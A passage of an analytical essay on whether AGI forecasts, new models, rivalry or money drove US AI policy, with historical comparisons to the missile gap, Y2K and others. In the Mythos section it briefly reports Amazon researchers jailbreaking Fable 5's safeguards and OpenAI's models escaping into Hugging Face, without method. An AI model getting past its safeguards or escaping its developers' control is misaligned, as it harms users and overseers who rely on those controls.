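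For measures that do depend on the date, governments could use the triggers that Sarma and colleagues propose. One is AI completing software projects that would take a person several weeks. At METR's doubling rate, the time horizon of the best public models would grow from 27 hours to 80 hours, or two working weeks, by about May 2027. Congress has often taken longer than that to hold a vote, so a government using such a trigger would need to write the law before the trigger is met.

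## Did the forecasts change policy, or did new models, rivalry and money?

Some policy decisions did follow the forecasts, but supporters and critics of the forecasts disagree about whether officials would have made them anyway. Officials were under pressure from new AI models, rivalry with China and the industry's money at the same time, sometimes in the same week.

### What would count as evidence

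A decision that comes soon after a warning is some evidence that the warning caused it, especially if little else happened in between. The best example is Britain, which quickly turned its AI taskforce into a safety body in 2023. The evidence is stronger when officials cite the forecast, but they may be choosing the reason that sounds best in public, so a private memo written before the decision would be stronger evidence than a speech given after it.

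A forecast was not enough on its own to change policy if officials heard it and did nothing, and it was not necessary if they rejected it but adopted the policy anyway. Neither kind of case proves that forecasts had no effect, because they may have made a decision slightly more likely or changed its details.

Ben Buchanan's account shows that AI companies were already telling the Biden White House that very powerful AI was close, and they have kept saying so since. Their warnings alone therefore can't explain why the White House began planning to vet new models in the spring of 2026 and not a year earlier.

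### The chip controls came before ChatGPT

Officials did not mention AGI when they explained the chip controls of October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release. Sebastian Mallaby, who wrote a book about the founding of DeepMind, thinks worry about AI was the real reason. In an interview for the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Trilemma + Open-Weight Proliferation + the "Singularity Delusion"*, he said that Biden's team was already taking AI seriously by that summer, and "that's why they put the chip export controls on China".

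The controls fit this account because they targeted the kind of chips needed to train a large model. But an official who had no view on AGI and wanted to keep AI out of Chinese weapons would have picked the same chips. Mallaby's claim is also about taking AI seriously, which is a much weaker belief than expecting AGI by a particular date.

### Racing without believing in AGI

The Trump administration is a much clearer case, because the officials most responsible for its race with China said publicly that they did not expect AGI soon. In August 2025, about two and a half weeks after the White House published its AI Action Plan, David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, wrote on X that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". Lichtenberg (2025) set out Sacks's reasons in *Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate*.

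Sacks wrote that the best models had similar scores and companies kept overtaking each other, whereas he thought the forecasters had expected one model to start improving itself and leave all the others behind. He said open models offered 80–90% of the capability at 10–20% of the cost. He also said people still had to give the models context and check their work, and that the models could not set their own goals. He called predictions of mass job loss "as overhyped as AGI itself". In the same post he praised competition among five American companies because it "helps America win the AI race".

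So a government can join an AI race without expecting AGI soon. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, had also dismissed imminent AGI. The AI Now Institute wrote that both the Biden and Trump administrations had acted as "chief enabler" of a "race to AGI". This may fairly describe what government help allowed the companies to do, but it attributes to Trump's advisers an aim that some of them had rejected.

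The idea of an AI race is older than officials' belief in AGI, although the forecasts may still have influenced Trump's policy if he inherited the race from officials who held that belief. In 2018, according to Transformer, Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. The Pentagon's request for AI money rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Most of the people asking for that money wanted better weapons and intelligence, and they could have made the same case if nobody had mentioned AGI.

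Money is another possible explanation. Nvidia, Microsoft, Qualcomm, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta each gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund, according to Transformer. Krishnan came to the White House from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, and Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, came from Scale AI. *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* (Basu, 2026) described the alliance between Trump's movement and Silicon Valley as an unlikely marriage of convenience that had lasted remarkably well.

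The donations are weaker evidence than the jobs. Each was about 0.4% of a fund that raised $239 million, and companies often donate to a new president regardless of what they want from him. The industry was also divided, with Nvidia lobbying to sell chips to China and Anthropic lobbying for tighter controls. And money, like the forecasts, did not always lead to policy. Even with the White House on the industry's side, Congress had twice refused to block state AI laws by December 2025, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) noted.

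### DeepSeek's R1 as a reason after the fact

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 on January 20, 2025, the same day Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI. Sacks later argued that R1 showed how competitive the race was and that "President Trump was right to rescind the Biden EO".

R1 can't have caused the revocation, which Trump had promised during his campaign. It probably had little to do with Trump's follow-up order of January 23 either, since American technology shares did not fall sharply over R1 until January 27. Sacks was using R1 to defend a decision Trump had already made.

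People who wanted tighter chip controls could also cite R1, since DeepSeek's chief executive had complained about the ban on advanced chips. A new model is more solid evidence than a forecast, but officials can still draw opposite conclusions from it.

### How the White House reacted to Mythos

Anthropic's Mythos model is a better test because it changed what officials did. Mythos could find unknown flaws in software and combine them into working attacks. Anthropic released it in April 2026, at first to only a dozen partner companies, so that they could repair their own systems.

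*How Anthropic's Mythos threw the White House AI strategy into chaos* (Ramkumar, Schwartz and Andrews, Wall Street Journal, 2026) is the closest reporting on the White House. It describes an April call in which Vice President JD Vance told the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceX, Google and Microsoft that the new models could help attackers disrupt small-town banks, hospitals and water plants. A White House briefing on the models' capabilities had helped to alarm him. Some of this concern came before the public knew about Mythos. Reuters' *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release* (2026), citing CNBC, places a similar call a week before the release.

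Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell then called bank chiefs to an urgent meeting in Washington, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026). In early May the Commerce Department announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test powerful models, and the White House was considering a formal role in vetting all such models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Kevin Hassett, Trump's chief economic adviser, said models should be released only "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug" (Bloomberg, *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says*, 2026).

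Six months earlier, the White House had rejected a warning from Anthropic. In October 2025 Jack Clark, the company's head of policy, wrote that people were pretending that AI could not threaten humanity. Sacks accused Anthropic of running a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to Axios' *New AI battle* (2025). After a model appeared that could break into banks, officials who had ignored the warnings started drafting a testing scheme. They cited cyberattacks on banks and water systems as their reason, and no date for AGI appears in the reporting on the April calls.

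Other changes between October and April weaken this comparison. Sacks had left his post as AI adviser, though Trump still listened to him, and Krishnan had also stepped back. The midterm elections were closer. One of the two sources for Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) also said that work on a framework for testing the AI that governments use was under way before Mythos came out.

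Officials were also reacting to what Anthropic had told them Mythos could do, and the company had an interest in being believed. By July a security expert was calling its warnings pure hype (Crilly (2026), in *Security expert*). That charge is hard to defend for the model's hacking ability, because Axios reported in May that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had matched it.

### Trump's retreat and the June crackdown

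Trump was due to sign an order on AI and cybersecurity on May 21 but called it off hours beforehand. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reported that he had spoken with Sacks, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg between the previous night and that morning. Trump said the United States was ahead of China and he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead". One source told Axios that he "just hates regulation".

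Sacks had reportedly told officials that he would not oppose the voluntary tests. He later warned Trump that they would work like a licensing system and that a future president could make them compulsory, according to Fortune (2026), citing Politico. The order that Trump signed on June 2 kept the tests voluntary and ruled out mandatory licensing. The May draft had done the same, according to Tech Policy Press, so Sacks was objecting to what the tests might become. The Executive Office of the President opened the order by crediting America's lead in AI partly to the country's refusal to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation".

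Rivalry and lobbying therefore weakened a safety measure that a new model had prompted. Business leaders reached the president in one night. His chief of staff and treasury secretary, who had been working on the order for weeks, were "blindsided" when he dropped it, according to Raw Story's *Panicked White House scrambles as 'red flashing light' warns of insidious risk* (2026), which summarizes a later Wall Street Journal investigation. Trump signed a weaker version twelve days after dropping the order.

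Ten days later, the administration acted much more forcefully. Anthropic had released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards, on June 9. Researchers at Amazon found a way around those safeguards (a "jailbreak"), and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Bessent about it on June 11. The next day the Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to deal with the problem, then barred it from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without approval. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it took both models offline that night (Herrera and Nolan, 2026, *The week that changed AI*).

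Herrera and Nolan call this the first time the US government had explicitly limited the release of a frontier model. It started with a phone call about a specific flaw, not with a forecast, but safety wasn't the only motive. The administration was already feuding with Anthropic over military contracts. The National Security Agency had also reportedly wanted emergency controls before Fable came out, after a South Korean company with suspected links to China was given access to Mythos. Mallaby pointed out that OpenAI also had a powerful hacking model and did not have to withdraw it. The government lifted the controls by July 1, after Anthropic added safeguards.

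Mythos had a lasting effect on how the White House handled new models. Senior officials met almost daily in the following months to discuss possible safeguards, according to Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* (2026), and the escape of OpenAI's models into Hugging Face in July added to their concern. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department had reviewed top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google by October. The goal of beating China did not change. Scott Kupor, a co-chair of Trump's AI task force, told Curi that everyone in the administration agreed "we need to win".

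### What the forecasts may have done beforehand

Forecasts may still have helped the government respond to Mythos. Without the testing centre created amid the alarm of 2023, the Commerce Department would have had to find testers and win the companies' trust during a crisis. The centre had kept testing models, so Mallaby goes too far in saying that Biden's work had been left to wither and that Trump's team had "zero building blocks" for regulation.

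Vance may also have been readier to listen. In the May 2025 interview where he almost certainly referred to *AI 2027*, he said he worried about AI destroying cybersecurity, and he raised the same danger with the company heads eleven months later. He might have had that worry without reading the scenario. But people often need some picture of a danger before they can recognize evidence of it. If the scenario gave Vance that picture, that would be a real effect of the forecasts, even though no official would ever cite one.

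The forecasts may also have affected policy by influencing AI companies. Anthropic has always said that it expects powerful AI to be dangerous, which is one reason it withheld Mythos and told the government about it. A developer that expected only ordinary progress might have released the model.

### What happens when people hear a date

Experiments avoid many of these difficulties, because the researcher decides who hears which forecast. Anil Menon of the University of California, Merced and Baobao Zhang of Syracuse University ran the one closest to this question in March 2024, with 2,440 American adults. Three randomly assigned groups read that experts expected AI to be able to replace workers in many professions by 2026, 2030 or 2060, respectively, and a fourth read no date. Everyone then estimated when AI would automate their own and other people's jobs, and said how worried they were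 and whether they supported measures such as limits on automation and more funding for AI research.

Reading any forecast slightly raised concern about unemployment but barely changed support for government action, according to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025). The forecast's date made little difference, though only the 2060 forecast significantly raised people's worry about losing their jobs, perhaps because it was easier to believe. According to the university's announcement, shorter timelines also made people slightly more anxious, which is hard to reconcile with that result.

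If the four groups were equal in size, each had about 610 people. With groups that size, an experiment has about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.16 standard deviations between two groups, which is a small effect. So Menon and Zhang would probably have noticed if an early date had moved opinion much, but they could easily have missed a very small shift.

The experiment in *Future Shock or Future Shrug* may also be weak evidence of how people react to hearing for the first time that AGI is close, because for many participants this may not have been news. In a 2023 survey reported in *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024), Americans who thought AGI would ever arrive gave a median guess of two years, or about 2025. Someone who expected that would have found any of the experiment's three dates later than they had thought.

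People's policy views are more closely connected to how dangerous they think AI is than to when they expect AGI. In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of 1,099 Americans, people who saw AI as riskier were more supportive of slowing its development. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study covering several countries, people who saw AI as a risk preferred rules that put safety ahead of innovation, but Americans and Chinese did not favour international rules. These are correlations, so fear of AI may not cause the policy views. A person who distrusts technology in general might both fear AI and want to slow it down.

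None of this work tested officials or congressional staff. Menon and Zhang asked about jobs, so their results don't show whether a near date makes people want safety tests, or whether talk of a race with China makes them want fewer. A policymaker may hear a forecast in a private briefing from someone they know and has the power to act on it, so they may react quite differently from a member of the public. One vice president's change of mind can also affect policy even if public opinion stays the same.

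### The cases compared

| Case | Role of a forecast | Safety response | Speed response | Best rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US chip controls, October 2022 | Possible, but officials did not cite one | None | Limits on China's chips | Military rivalry |
| British taskforce, spring 2023 | Warnings of extinction, with no clear date | A move to safety research | None new | Sunak wanted Britain to lead on AI safety |
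| Commission's AGI program, November 2024 | Central to the proposal | None | Congress did not create it | Companies were already spending heavily |
| DeepSeek's R1, January 2025 | None | None | A new argument for deregulation | Trump had already promised it |
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Sacks and Krishnan rejected imminent AGI | A testing role for the Commerce Department's centre | Faster permits and fewer rules | Rivalry with China, and ties to the industry |
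| Anthropic's warning, October 2025 | A warning of danger | None | An order against state AI laws followed | Officials distrusted Anthropic |
| Mythos, April to June 2026 | Indirect, through the testing centre and perhaps Vance | Voluntary tests before release | Trump weakened the order to protect the US lead | Sceptical advisers had left, and some work was already under way |
| Fable 5 jailbreak, June 2026 | None | Limits on access for less than three weeks | None | The feud with Anthropic, and fear of Chinese access |
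| Coxon's resignation and the accord, September 2026 | Coxon's warning implied a date | Voluntary company controls, but no federal law | Trump refused to slow down | Hacking incidents, polls and the midterms |

Apart from the British taskforce, officials' action on safety mostly followed something a model had done. Forecasts on their own led to proposals and hearings more often than decisions. Policies to speed up AI development are harder to attribute to forecasts, since the administration that went furthest in removing rules had the advisers who believed least in AGI. Biden's last chip rule, of January 2025, is still the strongest case that forecasts affected racing.

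### What would settle the question

Internal papers would help most in explaining the chip controls. A researcher could search drafts of the October 2022 rule, and the memos that went with them, for mentions of AGI and of when it might arrive. The Presidential Records Act opens Biden's White House papers to requests in January 2030, but he can keep some of them, including confidential advice, closed until 2037. Papers on Trump's response to Mythos will not be open to requests until 2034. Departments such as Commerce have to answer requests now, but they can withhold recent internal deliberations and anything classified. Finding no mention of AGI would be good evidence against the forecasts' influence only if the files were fairly complete.

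Repeated surveys of staff could show whether beliefs change before policies do. One model is *Support for AI Development* (2024), which asked Americans the same question every week for 82 weeks so that answers from before, during and after any incident could be compared. A similar survey could ask congressional and agency staff how likely they think AGI is by 2030 and whether they support a few specific measures. It would need about 385 people in each round to detect a rise in support for mandatory testing from 50% to 60%. If someone had started such a survey in 2024, it could have shown whether Mythos changed what staff expected of AI or only which measures they were willing to support.

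Staff could also take part in an experiment like Menon and Zhang's. One group would read a forecast that gives a date for AGI, another would watch a demonstration of a model breaking into a test system, and a third would hear about Chinese progress. Researchers could then compare how much each group wanted to spend on testing centres, chip controls or an agreement with China. Real officials would probably be reluctant to join, and their answers wouldn't commit them to any spending, but this is the most direct way to separate the effects of forecasts, new models and rivalry.

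Events that affect several governments at once make it possible to compare countries. Mythos alarmed officials in Washington and Europe in the same month, and the EU asked Anthropic about testing its banks. The White House plan was reportedly modelled on Britain's approach (Semafor's *White House reportedly weighs vetting AI models* (2026)). If governments that had taken the forecasts seriously since 2023 acted sooner or more effectively than equally exposed governments that had not, the forecasts probably helped. But there are few such countries, and Britain differs from the others in many ways besides having listened early.

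## What earlier alarms in technology policy led to

Older alarms about technology are easier to judge than the AI cases, because the feared dates have passed and governments have opened many of their files. Five are relevant to AGI: the fear of a German atomic bomb, the "missile gap" with the Soviet Union, Japan's plan for intelligent computers, the promise of molecular machines and the Year 2000 computer problem. These are famous cases, not a random sample, so they are better evidence of what an alarm can lead to than of what usually happens.

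### The fear of a German atomic bomb

In the summer of 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard drafted a letter to President Franklin Roosevelt, which Albert Einstein signed (reprinted in Carnegie Endowment, 2005). Szilard and Einstein thought that a nuclear chain reaction in uranium was close, and that a bomb was conceivable but much less certain. They gave no date for a bomb. Their evidence about Germany was slight. The country had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it controlled, and scientists in Berlin were repeating American experiments.

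Alexander Sachs, an economist who advised Roosevelt, kept the letter for about two months because he feared nobody would read it properly. On October 11, 1939, he read it to the president and stressed what the research could mean in German hands, according to the Library of Congress (2020).

The letter got Roosevelt's attention, and he set up a committee that at first had $6,000 to spend. The Nuclear Museum calls the letter vital, but for almost two years the government paid only for modest research. The large sums followed a July 1941 report by a British committee, code-named MAUD, which concluded that a uranium bomb would work and that the material for the first one could be ready by the end of 1943. The US government then moved from research to development, and by the end of the war it had spent about $2 billion.

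The fear of a German bomb was reasonable. Germans had discovered nuclear fission, and they quickly rebuilt a Norwegian plant that made heavy water, an ingredient for reactors, after an Allied raid damaged it, as HistoryNet recounts. But the German army had concluded in 1942 that a bomb would come too late to affect the war, and the Allies took more than two years to find this out.

A US military mission called Alsos followed the advancing armies and gathered evidence about Germany's atomic research. In Italy, two physicists told the mission that a German bomb would probably have taken at least a decade (Nuclear Museum). In November 1944 Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's chief scientist, found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany had no atomic weapons and was far behind in its reactor research. The U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944* quotes Goudsmit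 pointing out that this was eight months before the first American test.

The Americans carried on for several reasons. The project already had another target in Japan. In May 1943 planners had discussed dropping the first bomb on the Japanese fleet, and in September 1944 Roosevelt and Winston Churchill agreed that they might use it against Japan. Officials had also already spent most of the money, and stopping would have meant explaining the spending to Congress. Some were thinking about the Soviet Union. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, recalled hearing General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, say so at a dinner in March 1944. Rotblat left that December and is the only scientist known to have quit because there was no German bomb to fear.

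Attempts to restrain the bomb came late and mostly failed. In July 1945 Szilard collected about 70 signatures on a petition asking the president not to use the bomb on Japan without first offering terms, but it changed nothing. In 1946 Congress put atomic energy under a civilian commission with strict secrecy rules. An American proposal for international control failed, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949. Einstein said he would never have "lifted a finger" if he had known that the Germans would fail to build a bomb, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Virtual Tour*. Nobody seems to have decided beforehand what evidence about Germany would be enough to stop the project.

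### The missile gap

In November 1957, a month after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, US intelligence agencies predicted that the Soviets could have 500 intercontinental missiles by the end of 1962, or a year earlier if they rushed. The United States planned to have 65 by 1961.

Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA collection on the episode, reprints a chapter in which the journalist Fred Kaplan traces the number 500 to an earlier mistake about bombers. Air Force analysts assumed that the Soviet Union wanted to be able to destroy America's bases and cities, calculated that this would take about 500 bombers, and expected the Soviets to build that many. In 1955 American officers at a Moscow air show counted 28 of the new Bison bombers, which seemed to confirm a huge programme. CIA economists then found that the planes' tail numbers ended in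 10 to 14 and 20 to 24, but never 15 to 19 or 25 to 29, and concluded that the factory was building Bisons in batches of five, not ten. The bomber forecast collapsed, but the Air Force kept the figure of 500 and applied it to missiles.

The Air Force wanted a large missile force of its own, so high estimates of the Soviet force helped its budget. Its figures reached Stuart Symington, a Democratic senator who had once been Air Force secretary and hoped to be president. His informant, Thomas Lanphier, worked for Convair, which made America's Atlas missile. In August 1958 Allen Dulles, the CIA director, told both men that the Soviet Union had tested only six intercontinental missiles. Lanphier knew that Convair needed about 20 tests before it could call a missile ready. He concluded that the CIA was missing tests rather than that the forecast was wrong.

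President Dwight Eisenhower had better information from secret flights by U-2 spy planes but couldn't discuss it in public. Analysts at RAND, which advised the Air Force, also had poor information and didn't know it. In 1959 the other agencies' estimates began to fall below the Air Force's, but the CIA had stopped sending its estimates to contractors, so RAND saw little except Air Force figures. Its analysts prided themselves on testing their conclusions against a range of assumptions, but all of those assumptions were too high.

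John F. Kennedy used the missile gap in his 1960 presidential campaign. By then the intelligence agencies disagreed widely, as the August 1960 *National Intelligence Estimate*, published by the Office of the Historian, shows. They admitted that they had too little direct evidence and relied partly on arguments about what Soviet planners would want. They could not identify any operational launch sites apart from the test range.

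| Forecaster and date | Soviet launchers expected in mid-1963 |
|---|---|
| Air Force, August 1960 | 700 |
| CIA director, August 1960 | 400 |
| Army and Navy, August 1960 | 200 |
| Air Force, September 1961 | About 250 |
| Other agencies, September 1961 | 75–125 |

A later American estimate put the true number at 105–120 on October 1, 1963, according to the Office of the Historian. Even the lowest forecast from 1960 was nearly twice that, and the Air Force's was about six times as high. The Army and Navy came closest, but few people in the CIA or the Air Force had taken them seriously, partly because the two services competed with the Air Force for money.

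Satellites settled the argument over the missile gap. The first successful one, in August 1960, brought back more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights over it. Analysts then took another year to rule out the places where missiles might have been. In September 1961, in a second *National Intelligence Estimate* (Office of the Historian), the agencies cut their estimate of the current Soviet force to 10–25 launchers, with the Air Force dissenting. The United States had had more missiles all along. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* counts only two Soviet intercontinental missiles in place at the end of 1960.

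The same month, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara described the Soviet build-up as "deliberately paced, not a crash program" in his *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy*. He still recommended increasing American land-based and submarine missiles from 122 in 1961 to 1,887 in 1967. By mid-1963 the United States was to have 507 of them. By September 1967 it had 1,000 Minuteman missiles on land and launchers for 656 Polaris missiles at sea, according to McNamara's *Mutual Deterrence* speech (1967).

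McNamara gave Kennedy reasons for building more missiles that did not depend on a missile gap. He wanted enough missiles to survive an attack that the United States could hit Soviet bases and still hold some back to threaten cities, and he needed more than two years to add missiles if the Soviet Union sped up its buildup. In 1967 he argued that planners had to prepare for the "worst plausible case", but he admitted that the United States would not have needed so large an arsenal with better information about Soviet plans.

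The outcome for safety was mixed. The studies that contributed to the alarm had also shown that American bombers were dangerously exposed to a surprise attack. The new missiles were kept in hardened silos or on submarines, which made such an attack less tempting. McNamara refused the 3,569 missiles that the armed services wanted and saved about $10 billion over five years. He also refused to seek the ability to disarm the Soviet Union in a first strike, partly because it might provoke an arms race.

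The Soviet Union built up quickly anyway. American analysts had overestimated its force when it was tiny, but they underestimated it once it was growing. *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* projected 600–700 Soviet launchers in the 1968 fiscal year, up from an earlier forecast of 514–582. The American build-up may have been one cause of the Soviet one, although Soviet leaders also had other reasons.

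People who spread the claim of a missile gap may have believed it. In a later interview, WGBH's *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise*, McNamara said the Air Force had made its estimate in good faith. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev also encouraged the mistake by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. Politicians often treated what the Soviet Union could build as a prediction of what it would build, and the Pentagon did not start giving Congress probable figures instead of possible ones until January 1960.

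### Japan's Fifth Generation computers

In 1982 Japan's trade ministry began a ten-year project to build a "fifth generation" of computers that could reason from stored knowledge and understand ordinary language. The following year the Stanford computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned in a book that the United States could lose its lead. Members of Congress and their staff considered the book a must-read, according to Gizmodo's *DARPA Tried to Build Skynet in the 1980s*.

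DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, responded in October 1983 with the Strategic Computing programme. DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983) promised a new generation of "machine intelligence" and estimated that the first five years would cost about $600 million. Roland and Shiman (2002) calculate in their history, also titled *Strategic Computing*, that DARPA spent an extra $1 billion over ten years. DARPA commissioned the history but withdrew its support before they finished, which makes it easier to trust as an independent account.

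Roland and Shiman describe an argument inside DARPA over how to win support for the plan. Robert Kahn, who ran its computing office, wanted to pay for better chips, machine designs and software, and thought nobody could predict what the work would produce. Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, didn't think Congress would pay for that. He tied the programme to worries about Japan and to President Ronald Reagan's defence build-up, and he wanted military products by set dates.

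While Kahn was in hospital, Cooper had a colleague, Lynn Conway, rewrite the plan around three products: a driverless vehicle for the Army, an electronic assistant for Air Force pilots and a battle-planning system for the Navy. Cooper then pressed Kahn for a schedule. Kahn asked specialists what their fields might achieve in five or ten years with enough money, and DARPA turned the answers into charts running to 1993. Kahn was so embarrassed by the result that he insisted on leaving everyone's name off it.

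The vehicle was meant to cover 50 kilometres of open country at up to 60 kilometres an hour. DARPA thought this would need software that applied about 7,000 rules a second, when existing systems managed 50 to 100. A July 1983 draft had acknowledged that success depended on "technological breakthroughs". In 1987 the vehicle crossed about 600 metres of rough ground at about 3 kilometres an hour.

Roland and Shiman conclude that the programme never achieved machine intelligence but had some remarkable technical successes. It gave researchers access to faster computers and a service that made chips from their designs, and DARPA later moved the parts that worked into a programme for high-performance computing. Japan's project also missed its main goals. Its engineers built fast machines for logical reasoning, but few companies wanted them, and ordinary computers soon caught up. Japan's ambition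 was real, but neither government knew how to achieve it, and the United States still led in computing when both programmes ended in the early 1990s.

In 1984, with Japan's joint research projects in mind, Congress reduced the antitrust penalties for American companies that registered joint research with the government, and this change outlasted the alarm. Congress has therefore relaxed antitrust rules for a technology race before, although Dario Amodei wanted a waiver in 2026 for the opposite purpose, to allow talks about a slowdown.

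DARPA divided the budget among military products, basic technology, infrastructure and support, and set aside no separate money for safety. Its planners expected that defence against nuclear missiles would require "almost complete reliance" on automated systems, because people could not react fast enough. A new group, Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, objected that software would never be reliable enough for that. The group drew attention to the risk but did not stop the programme. The danger was limited because the machines did not work well enough for anyone to rely on them.

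### The nanotechnology initiative

Nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of billionths of a metre, raised both hopes and alarm. In the 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, the engineer Eric Drexler described machines that would build almost anything molecule by molecule, including copies of themselves. He warned that if these self-copying machines escaped control, they could consume the living world, an idea that became known as "grey goo". In 1992 he testified to a Senate subcommittee chaired by Al Gore.

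Officials later wanted the promised benefits of nanotechnology without the molecular machines. Mihail Roco, an engineer at the National Science Foundation, organised the government's proposal, and President Bill Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative in January 2000. Clinton spoke of materials ten times as strong as steel, a device the size of a sugar cube that could hold the contents of the Library of Congress, and detecting tumours only a few cells across. He said some of these goals might take 20 years or more. Federal spending on nanotechnology rose from about $270 million in 2000 to $863 million in 2003. In December 2003 President George W. Bush signed a law authorising about $3.7 billion more over four years.

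Drexler's idea had by then become a liability. Three months after Clinton's speech, the computer scientist Bill Joy argued in *Wired* that humanity should give up some research on self-copying machines, and researchers feared a public backlash. The Nobel-winning chemist Richard Smalley, who thought molecular assemblers were chemically impossible, wrote in a published exchange with Drexler that Drexler and people around him had "scared our children". The exchange appeared two days before Bush signed the law. An early version of the bill had called for a study of molecular manufacturing, Drexler's subject, but the final law called instead for a study of molecular self-assembly, which chemists could already do.

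Some of the concern about extreme risks made it into law. Congress told officials to consider the ethical and social effects of nanotechnology, including its possible use in developing artificial intelligence "which exceeds human capacity". That was 18 years before short AGI timelines began to reach White House staff.

Little money went to such questions. In the first budget request, about $28 million of $495 million (6%) was for ethical, legal and social questions, including worker training. For 2006, the government said it had spent about $38 million on research into health and environmental risks. The Woodrow Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, reviewed the projects and found that only $13 million, about 1% of the initiative's budget, went to work highly relevant to risk. The share for safety research grew later, when researchers found that some tiny particles and fibres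 could damage the lungs.

No one has built Drexler's assemblers. The vaguer promises are harder to judge. Roco predicted a trillion-dollar market by 2015, and by 2014 the consultancy Lux Research put it above that, but Lux counted the full price of finished goods that contained some nanoscale material. Much as with AGI, someone could claim the forecast had come true by choosing the right definition.

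### The Year 2000 problem

Programmers had long saved computer memory by storing years as two digits, so many machines would read the year 2000 as 1900. The threat came from a technical fault rather than a rival. The Social Security Administration began working on its systems in 1989. Peter de Jager, a computer consultant in Canada, made the problem much better known with a 1993 article, "Doomsday 2000", in the trade paper *Computerworld*. The consultancy Gartner estimated that repairs would cost $300–600 billion worldwide.

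In February 1998 Clinton set up a council under John Koskinen, a former budget official, to coordinate the work. That October, Congress passed a law that made it harder to use companies' statements about their readiness against them in court. The law also gave companies working together on repairs an antitrust exemption until 2001, which did not cover price-fixing or boycotts. That exemption may be the closest precedent for the narrow waiver Amodei wants. A second law, in July 1999, limited lawsuits over failures. Federal agencies spent about $8.5 billion on repairs, and the Commerce Department put the national total, including businesses, at about $100 billion.

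Very little went wrong on January 1, 2000. For a few days, the Pentagon lost some of its ability to process spy satellite images. In Sheffield, England, a hospital computer got mothers' ages wrong and miscalculated the risk of Down's syndrome for more than 150 pregnant women.

People still disagree about whether the money was well spent. The economist John Quiggin argued in *The Y2K Scare* (2005) that much of it was wasted, because countries and small organisations that had done little had few problems. He thought it would have been cheaper to let minor systems fail and then fix them. Defenders of the effort reply that places such as Italy and Russia relied less on old computers and benefited from repairs that American software companies had made to products used worldwide.

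The year 2000 repairs were probably necessary for some systems and wasted on others. People who tested copies of payroll and pension systems by setting the date to 2000 found real errors in programs that paid millions of people. The waste was more likely in the search through lifts, pumps and other equipment with embedded chips, most of which did not depend on the year. The US Senate's special committee on the problem, reporting in February 2000, thought the effort had been worthwhile, but nobody can observe what would have happened without the repairs, so it is unclear how much of the work was necessary.

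### What research on hype claims

Gartner, which had estimated the cost of the Year 2000 problem, has published "hype cycles" since 1995. These charts show expectations of a technology rising to a peak, falling into a "trough of disillusionment" and recovering to a steady level as people learn what it is good for. If AGI followed this pattern, a period of disappointment would be normal and would not show that the technology had failed.

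The evidence for a regular hype cycle is weak. Michael Mullany, a technology investor, reviewed Gartner's charts in *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016) and found that only a handful of more than 200 technologies had moved through the stages roughly as expected. Many appeared for only one year. In *Comparing Technological Hype Cycles* (2013), Harro van Lente, Charlotte Spitters and Alexander Peine compared internet telephony, gene therapy and high-temperature superconductors, and found that the pattern of excitement varied a lot. Gartner's analysts also place each technology on the curve by judgment, so the curve is a poor basis for predicting when AGI will arrive or when interest in it will fade.

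A group of mainly European researchers has developed a more careful theory, the sociology of expectations. In *The Sociology of Expectations in Science and Technology*, Mads Borup, Nik Brown, Kornelia Konrad and van Lente (2006) argue that a forecast attracts money and allies and gives people a common plan, as well as describing the future. Once enough people act on a promise, researchers have to meet it. This happened to Kahn's specialists in 1983, when their guesses about what might be possible became DARPA's milestones.

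In *Inventing Accuracy*, a 1990 study of missile guidance, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie suggested that people who produce technical knowledge are often less sure of it than those who use it secondhand. The missile gap fits this pattern well. Intelligence analysts wrote that they lacked direct evidence, while Symington and the RAND strategists, who only read the numbers, were confident. The pattern also holds when Kokotajlo's even odds turn into "AGI in 2028" in someone else's speech. It fits September 2026 less well, because the most alarmed people in the debate then were researchers inside Anthropic.

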